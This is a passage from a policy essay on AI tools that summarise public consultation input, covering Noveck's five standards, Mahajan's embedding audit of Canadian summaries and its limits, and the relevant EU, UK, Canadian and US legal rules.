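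Camden still offered more than some technology companies have. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* quotes OpenAI's call for experiments in democratic input on how its AI should behave. OpenAI said it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions, at least for now.

### Five standards for listening

*Democracy's Compression Problem*, a 2026 Reboot Democracy essay by the governance scholar Beth Simone Noveck, proposes five standards for governments that use AI to digest public input. She argues that any summary determines what an institution learns, and warns that listening without acting breeds cynicism. Some of her standards mostly require measurement, while others depend on someone having a duty.

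| Standard | What an outsider can test | What a test cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to what people said | The share of the summary's claims that match real comments | Access to the comments |
| Plurality, including disagreement | How much of each body of opinion is missing | A decision on which opinions need a mention |
| Traceability | Whether each sentence leads back to the comments behind it | A duty to keep the records |
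| Contestability | How many objections led to a correction | Somebody with the authority to make corrections |
| A link to decisions | Whether officials replied with reasons, and when | A rule that they must reply |

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, shows one way to test plurality. Canada's government had used language models, with human review, to process responses to a consultation on its AI strategy. Mahajan turned 5,253 responses on two topics into embeddings and measured how close each came to the nearest of the six sentences in the official summary for its topic. He then repeated the measurement with six randomly chosen responses in place of the summary sentences. The official summaries scored 9% and 8% lower than the random responses.

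He counted a respondent as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure, the summaries excluded 16.9% of people on one topic and 15.3% on the other. About 16% of any bell-shaped set of scores falls below that line, so the totals are less revealing than the differences between clusters. In a cluster marked by distrust of technology and its oversight, 88% of respondents counted as excluded, compared with none in a cluster about building public trust in AI.

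Mahajan calls this pattern unambiguous, which is too strong. The exclusion rate was under 1% for a cluster sceptical of AI in education and 50% for one that favoured transparency and regulation. Embeddings also reflect style, so six real comments may score well partly because they sound like other comments. They can place "AI belongs in schools" close to "AI does not belong in schools", so a summary that reversed someone's opinion might still score well. The audit also left out responses in French. It is good enough to help officials choose which comments to reread, but it can't prove that a summary is fair.

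Contestability is harder to build into software. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* says that democracy "institutionalizes losing", because minority protections and opposition rights let the losers challenge a decision later. An AI system has to optimise for something, and if that is consensus, dissent lowers its score. A designer can add a button for objections, but somebody outside the system must have the job of reading them. Texas Public Radio's *How AI could be used to strengthen democracy* (2026) reports Noveck's view that the central issue is who designs and controls a system, and whether it remains open to independent evaluation and human oversight.

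The choice of supplier affects how far anyone can check the tool. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls for open-source public platforms so that public bodies depend less on private vendors. Camden now says it will look for open-source tools where possible.

### What the law requires

Many rules on public-sector AI apply to decisions about individuals. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, requires departments to assess systems that help decide matters such as a person's benefit claim. The directive probably does not cover a summary of thousands of opinions, because the summary does not decide anything about an individual.

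The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote, but not tools that only summarise comments on a policy. Article 50 is more relevant to these tools, and normally requires an AI interviewer to make clear that it is an AI. It also requires a public body to label AI-written text that it publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A council could therefore publish an AI's summary without a label once an official had approved it.

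In the UK, the rules for these tools come mostly from older laws. Data protection law requires an impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk, and gives extra protection to information about health, which residents may well reveal when they discuss care. Equality law requires public bodies to consider the effects on groups such as disabled people. Camden carried out both kinds of assessment, plus one for AI. Central government departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools, but this policy does not bind councils.

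These rules barely cover whether a summary preserves dissent, but consultation law comes closer. English courts hold that a public body that consults, even voluntarily, must do so properly. It must ask while its plans can still change and conscientiously consider the replies. In the United States, agencies making regulations must respond to significant comments. In either country, an official who relied on a summary that left out a serious objection could be open to legal challenge, depending on the facts. Consultation law is harder to apply to Camden's project because the project was a general conversation, not a consultation on a specific proposal.

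The UK's petitions system offers a model for cases like that. The government responds to any petition on Parliament's website that reaches 10,000 signatures, so ministers have to give reasons but don't have to agree. Camden could adopt a similar rule for its next panel by promising a written reply within six months to each of the ten highest-ranked ideas, including whether it will bring more care in-house.
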